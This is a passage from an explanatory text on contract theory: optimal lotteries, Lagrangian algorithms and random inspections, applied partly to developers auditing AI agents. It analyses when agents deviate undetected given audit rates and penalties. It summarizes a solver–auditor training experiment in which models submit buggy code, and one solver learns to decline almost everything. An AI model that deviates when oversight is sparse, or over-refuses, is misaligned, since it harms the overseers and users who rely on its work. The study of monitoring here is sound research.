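The same argument can be shown on a graph of the best fixed profit against the utility promised to the agent. Each multiplier on the participation constraint sets a slope, and maximizing the Lagrangian at that multiplier finds the lowest line with that slope that lies on or above the curve. Solving the dual then gives the multiplier whose line is lowest at the required utility. The line's height there equals that of the curve's concave envelope, which is the highest expected profit a lottery can achieve.

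The mathematics predates its use in economics. *Non-Linear Programming with Randomization* derived similar optimality conditions for randomized decisions under only mild restrictions on the shape of the functions.

A principal therefore needs a true lottery exactly when the fixed problem has a duality gap. Another sign, from Shen and colleagues, is that the Lagrangian has at least two maximizers at the optimal multipliers and none of them meets the constraints. But a lottery can be necessary without this sign. In the two-contract example, the contract without effort is a maximizer and meets the participation constraint with 0.25 to spare. It is still a poor choice on its own, because that slack raises the Lagrangian but not the principal's payoff.

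### When the prices exist

The proof assumed that a line with finite slopes touches the curve. Slater's condition guarantees this if some lottery satisfies every constraint with room to spare. Because each recommended action has its own incentive constraints, that lottery must recommend every action with some probability, even actions the principal would never want, and make each one strictly better for the agent than the alternatives when it is recommended.

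Slater's condition is hard to satisfy. In the version of the example where effort could take any level between 0 and 1, cost and success both rose linearly with effort. No pay schedule then makes an effort of 0.5 strictly better than both 0 and 1, so the condition fails as soon as 0.5 is among the actions.

Shen and colleagues get around this by letting every constraint be broken by a small amount $\epsilon$. Any lottery that satisfied the original constraints now satisfies the looser ones with room to spare, so Slater's condition holds as long as the original problem has a solution. They prove that as $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero, a sequence of solutions to the relaxed problem converges to a best lottery for the original one. They can't say how close a relaxed solution is to a best lottery for a particular $\epsilon$. If actions and payments both come from finite lists, the difficulty doesn't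 arise, because finite linear programs have no duality gap even without Slater's condition.

### The algorithm

The computer starts with a guess at the prices and repeats two steps. In round $k$ it finds a contract $(a^k,c^k)$ that maximizes the Lagrangian at the current prices. It then raises the price of each constraint that this contract breaks and lowers the price of each one that has slack:

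$$\lambda_i\;\leftarrow\;\max(0,\ \lambda_i+\mu^k G_i),\qquad \gamma_{j,a^k}\;\leftarrow\;\max(0,\ \gamma_{j,a^k}+\mu^k H_j).$$

Here $G_i$ and $H_j$ are the values of $g_i$ and $h_j$ for this round's contract, $\mu^k$ is the step size, and the arrow means the new price replaces the old one. Incentive prices for actions other than $a^k$ do not change. After the last round, the computer gives each contract a probability equal to the sum of the step sizes from the rounds in which it appeared, divided by the total for all rounds.

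The table shows the first six rounds for the two-contract example, with a starting price of 1.6 and steps of $0.4/k$.

| Round | Step size | Price | Best contract | Utility promised | Shortfall from 0.59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 1.600 | effort | 0.300 | 0.290 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 1.716 | no effort | 0.858 | −0.268 |
| 3 | 0.133 | 1.662 | effort | 0.331 | 0.259 |
| 4 | 0.100 | 1.697 | no effort | 0.848 | −0.258 |
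| 5 | 0.080 | 1.671 | effort | 0.336 | 0.254 |
| 6 | 0.067 | 1.691 | no effort | 0.846 | −0.256 |

The multiplier keeps crossing 1.68, and the best contract switches each time. The switching never stops, because no single contract solves the problem. After six rounds, effort has 63% of the total weight, but the correct share is 50%.

This procedure is subgradient descent on $V$. Ordinary gradient descent needs a smooth function, but $V$ has a kink at 1.68, where two contracts tie. If a fixed contract is best, $V$ is smooth near its minimum and faster methods are available.

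### Why frequencies become probabilities

The history of the search contains the right probabilities because changes in the price add up the contracts' violations of the constraint. As long as the price doesn't hit zero, it changes each round by the step size times the violation. Dividing the total change by the sum of the steps therefore gives the average violation under the lottery built so far. In the table, the price has risen by 0.074 to 1.674 after round 6, and the steps add up to 0.98. The lottery thus falls short of the required utility by $0.074/0.98$, or about 0.076.

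If the price settles while the sum of the steps keeps growing, this average shrinks to zero. By then the contract with effort falls short of the requirement by about 0.25 and the one without effort exceeds it by about 0.25, so their weights must each approach one half. If a price reaches zero, the same division gives an upper limit on the average violation, so the lottery still satisfies the constraint in the limit.

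The lottery's payoff also has to be as high as possible. In every round, the contract visited maximizes the Lagrangian at the current prices, so its Lagrangian is at least as high as the best lottery's. Once the prices have nearly settled, each constraint with a positive final price holds with near equality on average, so the fines and bonuses roughly cancel over many rounds. The remaining payoff is close to the best lottery's.

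Shen and colleagues prove convergence when the multipliers exist and the step sizes satisfy

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\mu^k=\infty\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}(\mu^k)^2<\infty.$$

For any $\epsilon>0$, the lottery then eventually violates each constraint by at most $\epsilon$, and its payoff is at most $\epsilon$ below that of the best lottery. If the first sum were finite, as it is for steps of $1/k^2$, the Lagrange multipliers might stall short of the right values. The second condition makes the steps shrink fast enough for the multipliers to converge.

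The choice among qualifying step sequences greatly affects speed. After a thousand rounds with steps of $0.4/k$, the lottery in the example still falls short of the required utility by about 0.027, because the steps add up to only 3. With steps of $0.4/k^{0.7}$, they add up to about 9.5, and the shortfall is about 0.008. The general bounds follow the same pattern. If the steps shrink only slightly faster than $1/\sqrt{k}$, the number of rounds needed grows roughly with $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving the error takes about four times as many rounds. With steps of $1/k$, the guaranteed number of rounds grows exponentially in $1/\epsilon$, although the prices themselves can converge much faster if $V$ curves strongly enough near its minimum. These bounds depend on the number of constraints but not on the number of contracts the principal could offer.

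### Prescott's economy

Shen and colleagues test the method on a numerical example that Edward S. Prescott (not the Prescott of Prescott and Townsend) published in 1998. The agent chooses effort $a$ between 0.05 and 1.95 in steps of 0.025, and its utility is $\sqrt{c}+0.8\sqrt{2-a}$. Output is either 0.5 or 1.5. The chance of high output is 0.5% at the lowest effort, 50% at an effort of 1 and 80% at 1.075, so output depends heavily on whether effort exceeds 1. The principal is risk-neutral and must give the agent an expected utility of 1.895.

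Prescott's linear program gave this lottery:

| Recommended effort | Probability | Pay after low output | Pay after high output | Agent's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9.2% | 1.20 | 1.20 | 2.21 |
| 1.075 | 90.8% | 0.55 | 1.40 | 1.86 |

The agent gets more than it requires when the principal tells it to do almost nothing, and less when the principal asks for real effort, so the participation constraint holds only on average. The principal loses about 0.69 in the first case and earns about 0.07 in the second, and the two nearly balance out at these probabilities.

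The linear program allowed only payments in steps of 0.01. Its exact solution randomizes the payment after low output between 0.54 and 0.55 when the recommended effort is 1.075, and pays 1.19 instead of 1.20 in one case at minimal effort. The grid causes both effects, since Gauthier and Laroque's test shows that small amounts of noise in pay don't help with this kind of utility.

Shen and colleagues ran their algorithm for 4,000 rounds. The best contract set effort at 1.075 when the multiplier on the participation constraint was low and at 0.05 when it was high. They built the lottery from only the last 250 rounds or so, to leave out the early rounds, when the multipliers were poor and the steps were large. This lottery gave minimal effort a probability of 9.17%, compared with 9.24% in the linear program. Both are close to the exact answer, which is about 9.1% when payments can take any value.

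This lottery gains the principal only 0.001, in an economy where a working agent produces 1.3 on average. The best fixed contract, which requires an effort of 1.075 and pays about 0.59 or 1.48, earns −0.0011, while the lottery earns −0.0001. The gain is small because the agent's required utility of 1.895 is close to the 1.863 that the contract with effort provides. As in the two-contract example, the gain is the square of this difference. If the agent required about 2.04, the lottery would gain almost 0.03. Prescott's numbers are a good test of an algorithm, but they don't show that principals lose much by using fixed contracts.

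### How much faster it is

A linear program for this economy needs a variable for every combination of effort, output and payment, and an incentive constraint for every pair of effort levels. With 77 effort levels, 2 outputs and 201 payments, the program has 30,954 variables and more than 5,800 constraints. Halving the distance between effort levels doubles the number of variables and roughly quadruples the number of constraints.

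| Distance between effort levels | Lagrangian method | Linear program | Variables | Inequality constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.05 seconds | 1.69 seconds | 30,954 | 5,853 |
| 0.0125 | 0.16 seconds | 12.93 seconds | 61,506 | 23,257 |
| 0.00625 | 0.98 seconds | exceeds a laptop's memory | 122,610 | 92,721 |

The Lagrangian method's speed advantage grows with the size of the problem, from a factor of about 34 in the top row to about 80 in the next. On a much coarser grid, with effort levels 0.2 apart, the conference slides *A Lagrangian Approach to Optimal Lotteries in Non-Convex Economies* (Shen, Kubler and colleagues, 2025) report 0.006 seconds for the Lagrangian method and 0.05 for the linear program, a factor of only about 8. The linear program's times exclude setting up its matrices, so they understate its total time. However, it finds the exact optimum for its grid, while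 the Lagrangian method stops at an approximation.

A fine grid of effort levels is worth using because a coarse one leaves out small reductions in effort that would tempt the agent more than those it includes. When the levels are 0.025 apart, the most tempting deviation from an effort of 1.075 is to the next level down, and the square roots of the two payments must differ by about 0.45 to prevent it. If the agent could reduce its effort by any amount, they would have to differ by about 0.52. Reducing the spacing to 0.00625 lowers the effort the lottery assigns from 1.075 to 1.0625.

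The speed comes mainly from two features of the problem. Shen and colleagues call a problem decomposable if its payoff and constraints are sums of terms that each involve only one part of the contract. In Prescott's economy each term involves the payment for one output, so the computer can choose the two payments separately. With 201 possible payments, it has to compare 402 numbers for each effort level instead of 40,401 pairs. With ten outputs it would compare 2,010 numbers instead of more than $10^{23}$ combinations. A linear program can use this structure too.

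A linear program can't use partial concavity, which means that for a given action and given prices, some parts of the contract have a single best value that calculus can find. In Prescott's economy, the best payment after output $q$ satisfies

$$\sqrt{c(q)}=\frac12\left[\lambda+\sum_{\hat a}\gamma_{\hat a,a}\left(1-\frac{p(q|\hat a)}{p(q|a)}\right)\right],$$

or is zero if the right-hand side is negative. (The payment also can't exceed the upper limit of 2.) The agent's pay rises with the price on participation, and it is higher after outputs that a deviation $\hat a$ would make less likely. The computer needs no grid of payments at all.

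The formula also applies to the two-contract example, where $\lambda$ is 1.68. Without effort, there is no deviation to deter, so the square root of pay is 0.84 after either outcome. With effort, a multiplier of 0.64 on the incentive constraint gives square roots of 1.04 after a success and 0.04 after a failure. These values match the contract that the principal offers when the coin lands heads.

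These features let Shen and colleagues solve a much larger problem, in which a government taxes 25 types of worker who differ in productivity and in how readily they change their hours. The government sees only income, so it needs 600 incentive constraints to stop each type from posing as another. The Lagrangian splits into 25 separate problems, and two million rounds take about three minutes. Lotteries reduce the loss from hidden information from 7.16% of consumption to 6.91% if effort is capped, and to 5.21% if it isn't. The larger reduction requires threatening some workers with a tiny chance of having to earn enormous amounts. Few governments could carry out such a lottery, which is an extreme version of Prescott and Townsend's, where a household works 4.5 hours with probability one in nine.

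If a problem has neither feature, most of the speed advantage disappears. The computer must then search every combination of action and pay in every round, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of payments to set. The worst-case bounds still favor the Lagrangian method for large problems. If the numbers of actions, pay schedules and deviations are all $n$, the Lagrangian method's running time grows roughly with $n^4$, compared with $n^7$ for a standard linear programming method. But the Lagrangian method's running time also grows roughly with $1/\epsilon^2$, while linear programming needs only a little more time for each extra digit of accuracy. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that without additional structure their method isn't significantly faster in practice.

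### Contracts that last several periods

Many contracts last more than one period. For example, a developer might promise an agent lighter monitoring next month in return for careful work now. The agent's behavior today then depends on the monitoring it expects later, so the developer has to keep track of its promises. Economists often do this by carrying the Lagrange multipliers forward from one period to the next. Marcet and Marimon developed this method, which can fail when the problem isn't convex.

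Shen, Kübler and Zhou (2025), in *Recursive contracts in non-convex environments*, show that the method works again if the principal can use lotteries. The equations have to match the timing of the draw. If the agent commits itself before the current period's draw, each constraint needs to hold only on average over the draw. If it acts after seeing the result, the constraint must hold for every result. (They call the first kind of lottery "ex-ante" and the second "ex-post", the reverse of the usage for draws before and after the action in the earlier sections.)

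In their simplest example, a principal makes two payments, $c_1$ and $c_2$, each between 0 and 1, to an agent that likes risk. The agent requires $c_1^2+\beta c_2^2\ge 0.8$, with $\beta=0.95$. The cheapest fixed contract pays 0.894 in the first period and nothing in the second. If the principal can randomize only the second payment, it pays 1 with probability 0.842 and nothing otherwise, at an average cost of 0.842. If it can also randomize the first payment and the agent has to commit before the draw, it pays 1 in the first period with probability 0.8, at an average cost of 0.8. An agent that drew zero in this last scheme would get nothing in either period, so it would leave if it could.

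In the computation, the two kinds of lottery differ only in whether the multiplier on the constraint is set before or after the current action is drawn. If it is set before, the same multiplier applies to every possible draw, and the constraint has to hold only on average. A multiplier set afterward can depend on the draw, so the constraint must hold for each one. The multipliers $\lambda_i$ and $\gamma_{j,a}$ in the one-period problem differ in the same way. The choice affects whether the solution is feasible as well as its value. In a model of government debt and taxes, Shen and colleagues find that equations that impose the constraint only on average can produce policies that violate the taxpayer's budget constraint.

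Recovering the lottery itself takes more work than in the one-period case, because the computer also has to track how much utility the principal has promised for later periods. The computer again uses the weighted frequencies of the actions visited, this time at each point along a simulated path. The paper proves that this method converges but leaves open how to make it practical for large models.

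## Checking one action at random instead of always

The last two sections used lotteries to assign an agent's contract. A principal can also keep a single contract and check each piece of work at random. In the running case, where the agent gains 1 from an undetected deviation and loses 3 from one caught by an audit, the deterrence threshold is an audit probability of one quarter. A developer that audits every action therefore spends four times as much on audits as one that audits a random quarter of them, and gets the same compliance.

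An agent that is certain to be audited expects to lose 3 by deviating, but an expected gain of zero would be enough to keep it honest. Lowering the penalty would remove this excess but save nothing, because no agent incurs the penalty when all of them comply. Auditing less would save money, because audits cost money whether or not they find anything. The developer could spend a quarter of the usual time on every action, but such short audits might miss everything. Checking one action in four at random keeps each audit thorough.

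### Costly verification

Economists first studied this problem with hidden facts rather than hidden actions. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) models people with random endowments that only they can observe unless someone pays to verify them. Townsend used the model to help explain why firms borrow through simple debt. The borrower owes a fixed sum, and the lender examines the books only if the borrower reports that it can't pay.

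Suppose a project earns 10 or 2 with equal probability, the lender has to get back 4 on average, and an audit costs 1. If the lender audits every report of 2, the borrower pays 7 after a good result and 2 after a bad one. These payments average 4.5, of which 0.5 covers audits. A successful borrower keeps 3 by telling the truth. If it lies, the lender finds out and takes everything, so the threat is again larger than needed to keep the borrower honest.

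If the lender audits only four in seven reports of 2, the repayment after a good result can fall to 6.57, which leaves an honest borrower with 3.43. A liar has a 3/7 chance of paying 2 and keeping 8, which is also worth 3.43 on average, so a risk-neutral borrower has no reason to lie. Average spending on audits falls from 0.50 to 0.29, and the borrower keeps the difference.

In 1989, Mookherjee and Png made random audits central to the theory. They studied a risk-averse agent that reports its own income or loss, and found that the principal should generally audit at random and pay the agent more when an audit confirms its report. Only an honest agent can collect that reward, so it encourages honesty more cheaply than raising everyone's pay. In *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* (2026), Ahmadzadeh finds both features in a setting where the principal can't pay the agent and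 instead chooses which actions to mandate. With full commitment, the principal never inspects the most efficient types of agent and excludes the least efficient. It inspects those in between with probabilities strictly between zero and one, and rewards them if the inspection confirms their report.

### Inspecting a hidden action

*Contracts with Inspections* (Ezra, Leonardi and Russo, 2024) applies the idea to moral hazard. A task succeeds or fails, and success is worth 1 to the principal. The principal recommends an action $i$, promises a payment $\alpha$ for success, and commits to a probability of inspecting each set of actions. Inspecting an action reveals whether the agent took it. If the agent takes some other action $j$ and the principal inspects either $i$ or $j$, the agent gets nothing.

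Let $f$ be an action's chance of success, $c$ its cost to the agent, and $p_i$ and $p_j$ the probabilities of inspecting $i$ and $j$. The incentive constraint is

$$\alpha f(i)-c(i)\;\ge\;\alpha f(j)\,(1-p_i-p_j)-c(j)\qquad\text{for every } j\ne i.$$

The two probabilities can be added because the principal never needs to inspect $i$ together with anything else. Inspecting the recommended action alone reveals any deviation from it.

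Their example has three actions:

| Action | Chance of success | Cost to the agent | Cost to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Middling effort | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Full effort | 1 | 0.35 | 0.1 |

Without inspections, the principal has to pay the agent 0.5 to get full effort, because the agent prefers middling effort at any lower payment. This leaves the principal a profit of 0.5. If the principal always inspects for full effort, it can pay 0.35, which exactly covers the agent's cost of effort, and its profit after paying for the inspection is 0.55.

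Suppose instead that it inspects for full effort with probability $p$. Full effort has to be at least as good for the agent as middling effort and as doing nothing, which requires

$$\alpha\ge\frac{0.5}{1+p}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \alpha\ge\frac{3.5}{9+p}.$$

The principal wants to minimize $\alpha+0.1p$. While $p$ is below one third, middling effort tempts the agent more than doing nothing, and each extra percentage point of inspection lowers the required payment by at least 0.0028 at a cost of 0.001. Above one third, doing nothing is the stronger temptation, and an extra point lowers the payment by only about 0.0004, which is less than it costs. The best choice is therefore $p=1/3$, where both constraints give a payment of 3/8.

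| Scheme | Chance of inspection | Payment for success | Agent's utility | Principal's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 0 | 0.500 | 0.150 | 0.500 |
| Certain inspection | 1 | 0.350 | 0 | 0.550 |
| Random inspection | 1/3 | 0.375 | 0.025 | 0.592 |

The exact profit in the last row is 71/120. Ezra and colleagues give a different random scheme, with an inspection probability of 3/7, a payment of 7/20 and a profit of 17/28, or about 0.607. That scheme deters middling effort but doesn't deter the agent from doing nothing. An idle agent would succeed one time in ten and escape inspection four times in seven, so it would earn $0.35\times 0.1\times 4/7=0.02$, while full effort would earn it zero. The agent would therefore do nothing, and the principal's profit would be about 0.04. The example's point survives this error because the corrected scheme still beats certain inspection.

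The gain from inspecting at random can be far larger than in this example. Ezra and colleagues construct a case with $n$ actions in which the best fixed scheme earns at most $4/n$ of what a random one earns. A single inspection costs as much as the whole surplus from the best action, so a principal that always inspects keeps nothing. A principal that never inspects has to give nearly all the surplus to the agent, because each action is only slightly more tempting than the next. A principal that inspects half the time keeps half the surplus. With 40 actions, the random scheme earns ten times as much as the best fixed one, although the surplus is then less than a billionth of the value of success. The ratio can grow at most in proportion to the number of actions, so no example could do much better.

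A principal can sometimes do even better by asking for an action it doesn't want. In another of the paper's examples, full effort costs the agent 0.5 and always succeeds, and the principal can check for free whether the agent did nothing. The principal earns at most 0.355 from a scheme the agent obeys. But it can instead tell the agent to do nothing, promise 1 for success, and check half the time whether the agent did nothing. The agent disobeys by making full effort, gets paid only when that check doesn't happen, and just covers its cost. The principal also needs to check one time in four for a deviation that costs the agent less. It then earns 0.425. Myerson's result that the principal can always recommend the action it wants fails here because the rules make the possible penalties depend on the recommendation.

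### Finding the best random scheme

A principal monitoring $n$ actions can inspect any of $2^n$ sets of them, each with its own probability. But the agent cares only about how likely the principal is to inspect each action, and many distributions over sets produce the same likelihoods. Ezra and colleagues prove that if inspection costs are submodular, meaning that adding an action to a set costs no more after the set has grown, then the distribution with the lowest expected cost uses nested sets. Suppose a developer needs to check file access in 50% of cases and test logs in 30%. It should check both in 30% of cases and file access alone in another 20%, because checking them together as often as possible minimizes the expected cost. With submodular costs, the best scheme needs at most $n+1$ sets, and an algorithm can find it in time polynomial in $n$.

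The next wider class of cost functions, XOS, uses several price lists for the individual actions, and the cost of a set is the highest total that any list gives. An algorithm that learns costs by querying sets may need exponentially many queries, because a few sets can cost slightly less than a huge number of others of the same size. *Contract Design Beyond Hidden-Actions* (Ezra, Leonardi and Russo, 2026) shows that for subadditive costs, where a joint inspection never costs more than its parts, no polynomial-time method can get arbitrarily close to the best scheme in every case. These results rule out an efficient method that works for every cost function in these classes, but a developer with only a handful of checks can try all the sets.

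### Ever larger rewards for ever rarer inspections

These results depend on the rule that the principal may only withhold pay. Without it, the principal in the three-action example could promise to pay only if it inspects and finds full effort. If it inspects one time in ten, it has to offer 3.5 to cover the agent's cost of 0.35, and its profit is 0.64. If it inspects one time in a thousand, it has to offer 350, and its profit is 0.6499. As inspections become rarer, the profit approaches 0.65, the entire surplus, but never reaches it, because with no inspections the agent has no reason to work. No contract is optimal, because the principal can always find another with a higher profit.

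In some of the problems described earlier, a best contract exists only when lotteries are allowed. Here, allowing lotteries means there is no longer a best contract, because payments have no upper limit and keep growing along a sequence of ever better contracts.

*Clause for Concern* (Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same thing happens when an inspection reveals more about the result of the work rather than the action itself. The principal gets a free signal first and can then pay for an inspection. For example, a customer that buys code from an AI company can see for free whether the code compiles, then pay an expert to read it. The hidden action is the company's choice of model, since it may quietly use a cheaper one than the customer expects. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) extends the model and proves that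 a customer that can commit to inspection probabilities can come as close as it likes to the profit it would make if inspections were free. It can reach that profit exactly only if some contract that would be optimal with free inspections never uses an inspection that actually costs money.

The large, rare fine usually credited to Becker follows the same logic with the sign reversed. Raising the penalty in the running example from 3 to 9 lowers the audit probability needed for deterrence from 25% to 10%, and a penalty of 99 lowers it to 1%. If penalties have no upper limit and imposing them has no downside, the developer always gains by making them heavier and auditing less.

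False alarms don't stop this process by themselves. With the error rates used earlier, where an audit catches 80% of deviations and wrongly flags 10% of honest work, an honest agent expects to lose 0.10 per action when the penalty is 3. As the penalty grows without limit, the expected loss rises only to 0.14, because audits become rarer almost as fast as penalties become heavier. But the losses become concentrated, so that a few honest agents suffer enormous losses and the rest suffer none. A risk-averse contractor would refuse such terms or demand high pay to accept them. The largest usable penalty is probably lower for an AI agent anyway, because a developer can shut it down or revoke its permissions only once, and a model may learn nothing from a penalty that training almost never applies.

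### Two ways to restore a best contract

Saig and colleagues prove that either of two restrictions, both already proposed in *Clause for Concern*, guarantees that a best contract exists. The first caps the agent's payment after an inspection at what it would have got without one. This suits inspections that look for faults, and the rule in Ezra and colleagues is of this kind. Under the second, the principal commits to payments but can't commit to inspection probabilities, so it inspects only when that is in its interest.

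One of their examples shows how much these restrictions can matter. A provider can use a free model that is worth nothing to the customer or one that costs 1 to run and is worth 2. The free signal reveals nothing, but an inspection that costs 1 reveals which model the provider used. A customer that always inspects pays 1 to the provider and 1 for the inspection, so it earns nothing. If it inspects with probability $p$ and pays $1/p$ only after a good inspection, it earns $1-p$ on average, which approaches 1 as $p$ shrinks.

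With the cap, the customer also has to pay $1/p$ when it doesn't inspect. Its profit is then $2-1/p-p$, which is zero if it always inspects and negative otherwise.

If the customer can't commit to inspections, it needs a reason to inspect a provider it expects to be honest. The contract can create one by making the customer pay more when it doesn't inspect. If the extra payment equals the cost of an inspection, the customer is indifferent and can credibly inspect at random. *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (2023) describes a contract of this form from Jost (1991), in which the principal either carries out the inspection or pays its cost to the agent. Here the provider must get at least $1/p$ after a good inspection and $1+1/p$ without one, so the customer's profit is at most $1-1/p$, which again can't be positive.

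Either restriction therefore eliminates the whole gain from randomizing in this example. In general, random inspection never does worse than the best fixed policy under either restriction, and it sometimes does better. Saig and colleagues found such cases using optimization software, and the corrected three-action example is another, with profit rising from 0.55 to 0.592 under a cap. Saig and colleagues leave open how large the gain can be.

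The restrictions also make the best profit harder to compute. A customer with full commitment can find the limit of its profit by setting all inspection costs to zero and solving a linear program. Without commitment, even approximating the best profit to within a constant factor is NP-hard, so no efficient method works in every case unless P = NP.

### Contracts for AI work

Saig and colleagues also computed contracts from data on real language models. For a set of 805 general questions, the provider could use GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini or GPT-4o. The customer could see for free whether an answer was longer than 250 characters, and could pay to have human judges compare it with GPT-4's answer. They assumed that an answer preferred to GPT-4's was worth $2 to the customer. Under the best contract, the customer inspects every short answer and pays $0.47 if the judges prefer it, but pays $0.03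 for a long answer without inspecting it. This contract leads the provider to use GPT-4o and earns the customer $1.00 per question, 14% more than the best contract that can't adapt to the answer's length. The provider can gain too, because GPT-4o is worth paying for only when the customer can inspect.

In the second experiment, six OpenAI models, the strongest of which was GPT-5, repaired bugs in real software. The customer first ran two tests and could then pay for eight more. When tests are cheap, the best contract has the customer run the extra tests if the first two pass, to confirm good work. As tests get more expensive, the customer instead runs the extra tests if the first two fail, to give the provider a second chance, and eventually stops running them at all.

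In these contracts, the first signal alone determines whether to inspect, so they measure the value of inspecting selectively rather than at random. They also assume that the provider maximizes profit, and they were not tested on real companies.

### Audits without commitment

The developer in the running case penalizes agents but doesn't pay anyone for audits it skips. If it can't commit to an audit rate, it plays the inspection game described earlier, where both sides choose at random.

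Let an audit cost the developer $k$, and let a deviation that it fails to catch cost it $h$. If the agent complies with probability $q$, an audit catches a deviation with probability $(1-q)d$ and so brings an average benefit of $(1-q)dh$. The developer is willing to randomize only if this equals $k$, and the agent is willing to randomize only if the audit rate equals the deterrence threshold. The equilibrium is therefore

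$$q^*=1-\frac{k}{dh}\qquad\text{and}\qquad p^*=\frac{g}{d\,(g+L)},$$

provided that $k$ is less than $dh$.

Each side's behavior depends on the other side's payoffs. The penalty $L$ appears only in the formula for the audit rate, so a heavier penalty reduces audits without changing compliance. In the table, $g$, $d$ and $h$ are 1 and $k$ is 0.2.

| Penalty | Audit rate | Compliance | Spending on audits per action | Share of actions that are undetected deviations | Developer's total loss per action |
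|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 80% | 0.050 | 15.0% | 0.20 |
| 9 | 10% | 80% | 0.020 | 18.0% | 0.20 |
| 99 | 1% | 80% | 0.002 | 19.8% | 0.20 |

As the penalty rises, the developer saves on audits but loses the same amount through deviations it no longer catches. If it could commit to auditing 25% of actions with a penalty of 3, every agent would comply and it would lose only 0.05 per action. Heavier penalties would then help. A penalty of 9, for example, would reduce the loss to 0.02.

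Without commitment, the developer has to change its own incentives to raise compliance. If better tools cut the cost of an audit from 0.2 to 0.05, compliance rises to 95%. Heavier penalties would also raise compliance if the developer collected them as fines, because it would gain $h+L$ from each catch. With the audit cost still at 0.2, compliance would be 95% at a fine of 3 and 98% at a fine of 9. Retraining an agent or revoking its access brings in no such income.

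Agarwal and colleagues derive the same kind of equilibrium for two language models in training, a solver that answers questions and an auditor that may challenge the answers. Their auditor earns a reward $r_{\text{catch}}$ for exposing a bad answer and pays $r_{\text{audit}}$ for every audit, plus a further $r_{\text{fp}}$ if the answer turns out to be good. The solver answers honestly with probability

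$$\frac{r_{\text{catch}}-r_{\text{audit}}}{r_{\text{catch}}+r_{\text{fp}}}.$$

With the rewards used earlier (1 for a catch, minus 0.2 for each audit), this is 80%. Doubling the reward for a catch raises it to 90%. Adding a penalty of 0.5 for each audit of a good answer lowers it to 53%, because bad answers must then be much more common for auditing to be worthwhile. Penalizing false alarms to make the auditor more careful may therefore make the solver less honest.

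Models in training may never settle at this equilibrium. They gradually shift their behavior toward whatever currently earns more reward, and Agarwal and colleagues note that such learners don't generally converge to the mixed equilibrium. The same paper suggests that, because the models adapt slowly, a controller that keeps adjusting the rewards might hold them near a point that isn't an equilibrium, where the solver is honest and the auditor seldom has to act.

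### The solver and auditor experiment

To test this, Agarwal and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model. The solver either wrote a program or declined to answer. The auditor saw the program and could respond with a single test meant to expose a bug. After each round of training, a controller chose one of eight reward schemes for the next round, favoring those that had recently led to good results. It ranked correct programs highest, followed by bugs the auditor caught, refusals, and finally bugs the auditor missed.

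With the adaptive controller, the share of problems on which the solver submitted a wrong program fell from 62% to 29% over 80 rounds. The share stayed at about 60% under two fixed reward schemes, and at 62% when the solver trained alone for the same number of steps. On 400 new problems from another benchmark, it was 57% with the adaptive controller and 84% with the simpler fixed scheme.

Part of the improvement came from declining to answer. The solver declined so many of the new problems that it solved fewer overall than under the simpler fixed scheme, and it did worse than the untrained model by the researchers' own measure of value. But it was also right more often when it did answer, so it hadn't merely learned to refuse. By contrast, under a cruder reward scheme, a solver that trained alone and earned a positive reward for declining ended up declining almost everything.

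The experiment is weaker evidence about auditing than about adaptive rewards. Each method had only one training run. The researchers also ran every program against known tests, so the rewards could depend on bugs that the auditor had missed, whereas in the theory an undetected deviation looks exactly like good work. And they didn't vary the penalty alone, so the experiment didn't test whether heavier penalties reduce auditing and leave honesty unchanged.

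### A random signal before the audit

A principal that can't commit to an audit rate may still be able to commit to payments that depend on a public random draw. Strausz showed in *Mitigating Non-Contractibility with Interim Randomization* (2001) that this can partly make up for the fact that a contract can't oblige the principal to audit. The contract depends on a random signal that arrives partway through the interaction. The best contracts are therefore random, and they can achieve outcomes that no mixture of fixed contracts can.

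In the running case, suppose the developer can't pay the agent less than zero, and a contract can make the developer pay 0.2, the cost of an audit, whenever it fails to produce an audit report. The developer then spends 0.2 per action whether or not it audits, so it is willing to audit a quarter of all actions at random, and every agent complies. No fixed contract costs the developer less. Any contract that leads to audits must make auditing one of the developer's cheapest options, and auditing costs at least 0.2. Without audits, every agent deviates and the developer loses 1. The minimum of 0.2 per action also applies to any lottery over fixed contracts that the developer draws before the agent acts.

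Now suppose a public draw takes place after the agent acts. With probability one quarter, the draw selects the action for an audit, and the developer owes 0.2 unless it produces a report. Otherwise, the developer owes nothing and doesn't audit. The agent has to act before the draw, so it faces an audit rate of one quarter and complies. The developer spends 0.2 on a quarter of the actions, an average of 0.05 per action, which is exactly what it would spend if it could commit.

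Random checking gains from the timing of the draw. The agent acts before it knows the result, so its incentive constraint has to hold only on average across the possible results. The developer's incentive to audit has to hold after the draw, but only when the result calls for an audit.

Outsiders can also check the scheme more easily than a promised audit rate. Anyone can see whether a public draw required an audit and whether a report followed, whereas a single skipped audit doesn't show whether the developer kept a promise to audit one action in four. The draw has to be outside the developer's control, and someone has to enforce the payment.

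The developer wouldn't need the signal in this example if it could lower the agent's regular pay. An agent that collects 0.2 whenever an audit is skipped, which happens three times out of four, expects to receive 0.15 on average. It could therefore accept 0.15 less in regular pay, which would bring the developer's cost back down to 0.05. A human contractor might agree to that, but an AI agent that earns nothing has no pay to give up.

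## Dividing a fixed audit budget among many agents

A developer with many agents must decide which streams of work to audit and how often. Suppose its hundred streams now share an average of ten audits a day instead of fifteen. In every stream the agent still gains 1 from an undetected deviation and loses 3 if caught, so the deterrence threshold is 25%. Let $H$ be the harm the developer avoids when the agent in one stream complies for a day.

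If the developer audits all hundred streams at a rate of 10%, a deviating agent expects to gain $0.9\times 1-0.1\times 3=0.6$, so every agent deviates. If it audits 40 streams at 25% instead, and the agents know which streams these are, it still uses ten audits a day but 40 agents comply. The other 60 deviate, as they would have done anyway. (The even rate does catch ten deviations a day. But even if catching a deviation undid all its harm, that would save only $10H$, compared with $40H$ from deterrence.)

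The value of auditing one stream at rate $p$ is a step:

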